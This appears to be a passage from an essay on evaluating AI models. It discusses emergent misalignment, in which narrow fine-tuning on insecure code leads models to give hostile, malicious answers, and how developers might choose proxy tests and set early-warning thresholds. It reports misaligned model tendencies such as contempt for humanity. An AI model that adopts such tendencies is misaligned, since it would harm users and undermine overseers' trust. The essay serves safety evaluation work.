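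Insecure code and contempt for humanity don't look alike, so a tester who grouped behaviours by similarity would have had no reason to check for one after seeing the other. Grouping them by origin would at least have led the tester to ask what else the same training had changed. But the tester would need a detailed record of that training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report that training on the same insecure code did not have a similar effect when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. If the record listed only "trained on insecure code", the tester would have put both models in one group.

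Emergent misalignment changes what a model tends to do more than what it can do. The original GPT-4o could presumably have written the same hostile answers if someone had found a way to get them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes this distinction in its definition, which excludes changes that come from a loss of ability. These experiments show that one piece of training can change tendencies in unrelated areas, but not that training a model to write insecure code would make it better at virology.

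Nobody seems to have predicted the effect before the first experiments. Betley and colleagues call it unexpected, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it was discovered by accident. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an anonymous summary, mentions a survey of AI safety experts taken before the experiments and calls the outcome a prediction failure. Grouping by origin could have prompted a wider search, but no one has reported that it did.

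Since then, researchers have learned to predict where the effect will be strongest. Before fine-tuning a model, Li and colleagues recorded its internal activity on the fine-tuning data and on 822 test prompts. The closer a prompt's activity was to the average for the fine-tuning data, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. They averaged the prompts in batches of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each model, both of which make the correlation stronger. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

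This prediction combines both kinds of grouping. Li and colleagues had to know the training data, which is a fact about origin, and then measured inside the model how similar each prompt was to that data. Their method predicts where a known side effect will appear, but it wouldn't have shown in 2024 that the side effect existed.

Risky fine-tuning doesn't always produce the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Li and colleagues cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average by converting training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping its content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that minor properties of the data made a large difference. So a record of risky fine-tuning, even a detailed one, is a good reason to test widely, but it doesn't reliably predict what the tests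 will find.

Researchers disagree about whether the misaligned models share a mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a pattern of internal activity that was present in one Qwen model before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding it to the original model caused misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention-head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model.

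Li and colleagues found a limit to this sharing. In an OLMo model, the internal direction associated with misalignment was similar after training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but not after training on bad medical advice and on insecure code (−0.04). When they tried to correct the medical model by removing the insecure-code model's direction, it became more misaligned. Evaluators who saw only the models' answers might have grouped the two together and applied a fix that made one of them worse.

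### Four combinations of behaviour and origin

Suppose an evaluator has tested a model for one skill and wants to know about another. The two skills behave alike if earlier models' scores on them rise and fall together after accounting for general ability. They share an origin if the same training or the same mechanism produces both. The four combinations below are reconstructed from the arguments on each side, and no developer appears to use them.

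| Behaviour and origin | What a result on one skill suggests about the other | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Alike, shared origin | A similar result | A short direct test, repeated when training changes |
| Alike, separate origins | A similar result, but only if the developer trained for both | A full direct test of any model with unusual training |
| Unlike, shared origin | Little about its level, but training that changed one may have changed the other | The same test before and after that training |
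| Unlike, separate origins | Nothing | A full direct test |

Finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them are probably similar behaviors with a shared origin, since both depend on understanding programs. A low score on finding flaws is therefore some reassurance that the model is weak at exploitation too. But missing a dangerous model usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the evaluator should still run a short exploitation test before relying on that score.

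Hacking and virology scores might rise and fall together only because large companies train for both. If so, a high hacking score is a reason to expect strong virology only in another general-purpose model, and a low score is no reassurance about a biology firm's model. The evaluator should ask what the developer trained for and, if the answer is unclear, test virology directly.

Skills with a shared origin can behave differently because one of them needs something extra, or because one is harder to show. Suppose a complete attack has ten independent steps and a model has the same chance of success at each:

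| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

As the chance of success at each step rises from 50% to 70%, results on the complete attack barely change, so the two tests seem unrelated. Between 80% and 95%, success on the complete attack goes from rare to likely. An evaluator who knew that both tests depend on the same skill would keep tracking the step scores, whereas one who grouped the tests by early scores would have separated them just before the step scores became most useful.

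Emergent misalignment is another case of dissimilar behaviours that share an origin, although it concerns tendencies rather than capabilities. In such cases, evaluators should compare the model before and after the training in question, using tests that cover areas the training didn't mention. When testing for capabilities, they should use versions of the model that don't refuse requests, both before and after, so that a change in willingness isn't mistaken for a change in ability.

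If two skills neither behave alike nor share an origin, a tester has to test both. For example, a model's poor result on persuasion would be no reason to skip testing it on chemistry.

Evaluators outside the company often won't know whether two skills share an origin. The safer assumption depends on the decision. When deciding whether to skip a test of one skill because of results for the other, they should assume separate origins, because the correlation between the skills might not hold. When deciding what to retest after new training, they should assume a shared origin, because the training might have changed both skills. This requires more testing than using one assumption throughout, but it guards against both skipping a needed test and overlooking a skill that training changed.

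### Choosing proxy tests

The choice between proxies also depends on how the developer trained the new model. In the earlier example of a literary hoax, a quiz on the dead poet's life predicted past models' skill at imitating the poet better than an exercise in imitating a living novelist did. The quiz is the better proxy if the developer used much the same training as others. If the training was new, the novelist exercise is safer, provided that imitating either writer uses the same mechanism, because the exercise should still predict skill at imitating the poet when factual knowledge and writing skill no longer go together.

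OpenAI's use of biology tests to indicate chemistry ability is reasonable as long as both abilities come mainly from the same broad scientific training. It would become risky if the company added a lot of chemistry data, and a direct chemistry test would then be justified. Meta's practice of looking at coding ability before testing for cyber risk has better support, since programming solutions predicted hacking ability almost as well as hacking solutions did.

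Before relying on a proxy, a developer can test it by fitting the prediction to all the models except those trained in one particular way, then checking how well it works on the excluded models.

### Setting the level for an early warning

An early-warning threshold should be lower than the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. Google's tracked capability levels, which cover less severe harm, could serve as such thresholds. The gap should be larger when predictions tend to be less accurate. If a hacking score of 70 indicates a dangerous capability and predictions are typically off by 5 points, a developer might run the full test at a predicted score of 60, which leaves a margin of twice the typical error.

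Results from early 2025 show how a change in training can make such a margin too small. For the three conventional models, the typical error in mathematics was about 0.5 units (the square root of 0.24), so a margin of two typical errors would have been about 1 unit. All five reasoning models were at least 2.1 units better than predicted, so a warning system based only on predicted scores could have missed all of them.

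A new training method, a large new source of data on a dangerous subject, or fine-tuning on harmful examples should therefore trigger the full test, whatever the predicted score. Developers know about these changes before they have any scores, and can schedule the tests while training is under way. Outside evaluators would need developers to tell them about the changes.

The threshold also has to leave enough time to respond. In the ten-step example, suppose each generation of models improves the chance of completing a step by 10 percentage points, and a developer wants to act before the complete attack succeeds 10% of the time. The attack passes that level when the chance at each step reaches 80%, so a warning at 70% gives the developer one generation to respond. A warning based on the complete attack would probably come too late. When the chance at each step is 70%, the complete attack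 succeeds only 2.8% of the time, and an evaluator who made 20 attempts would more likely than not see no successes.

The best available warning of a new skill is probably a set of tests, one for each part the skill would need, such as planning, specialist knowledge and avoiding detection. But a model might combine parts that nobody thought to test, or have every part and still fail to combine them. Song and colleagues conclude that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, so finding none of the parts in a model would not prove that it lacks the skill.
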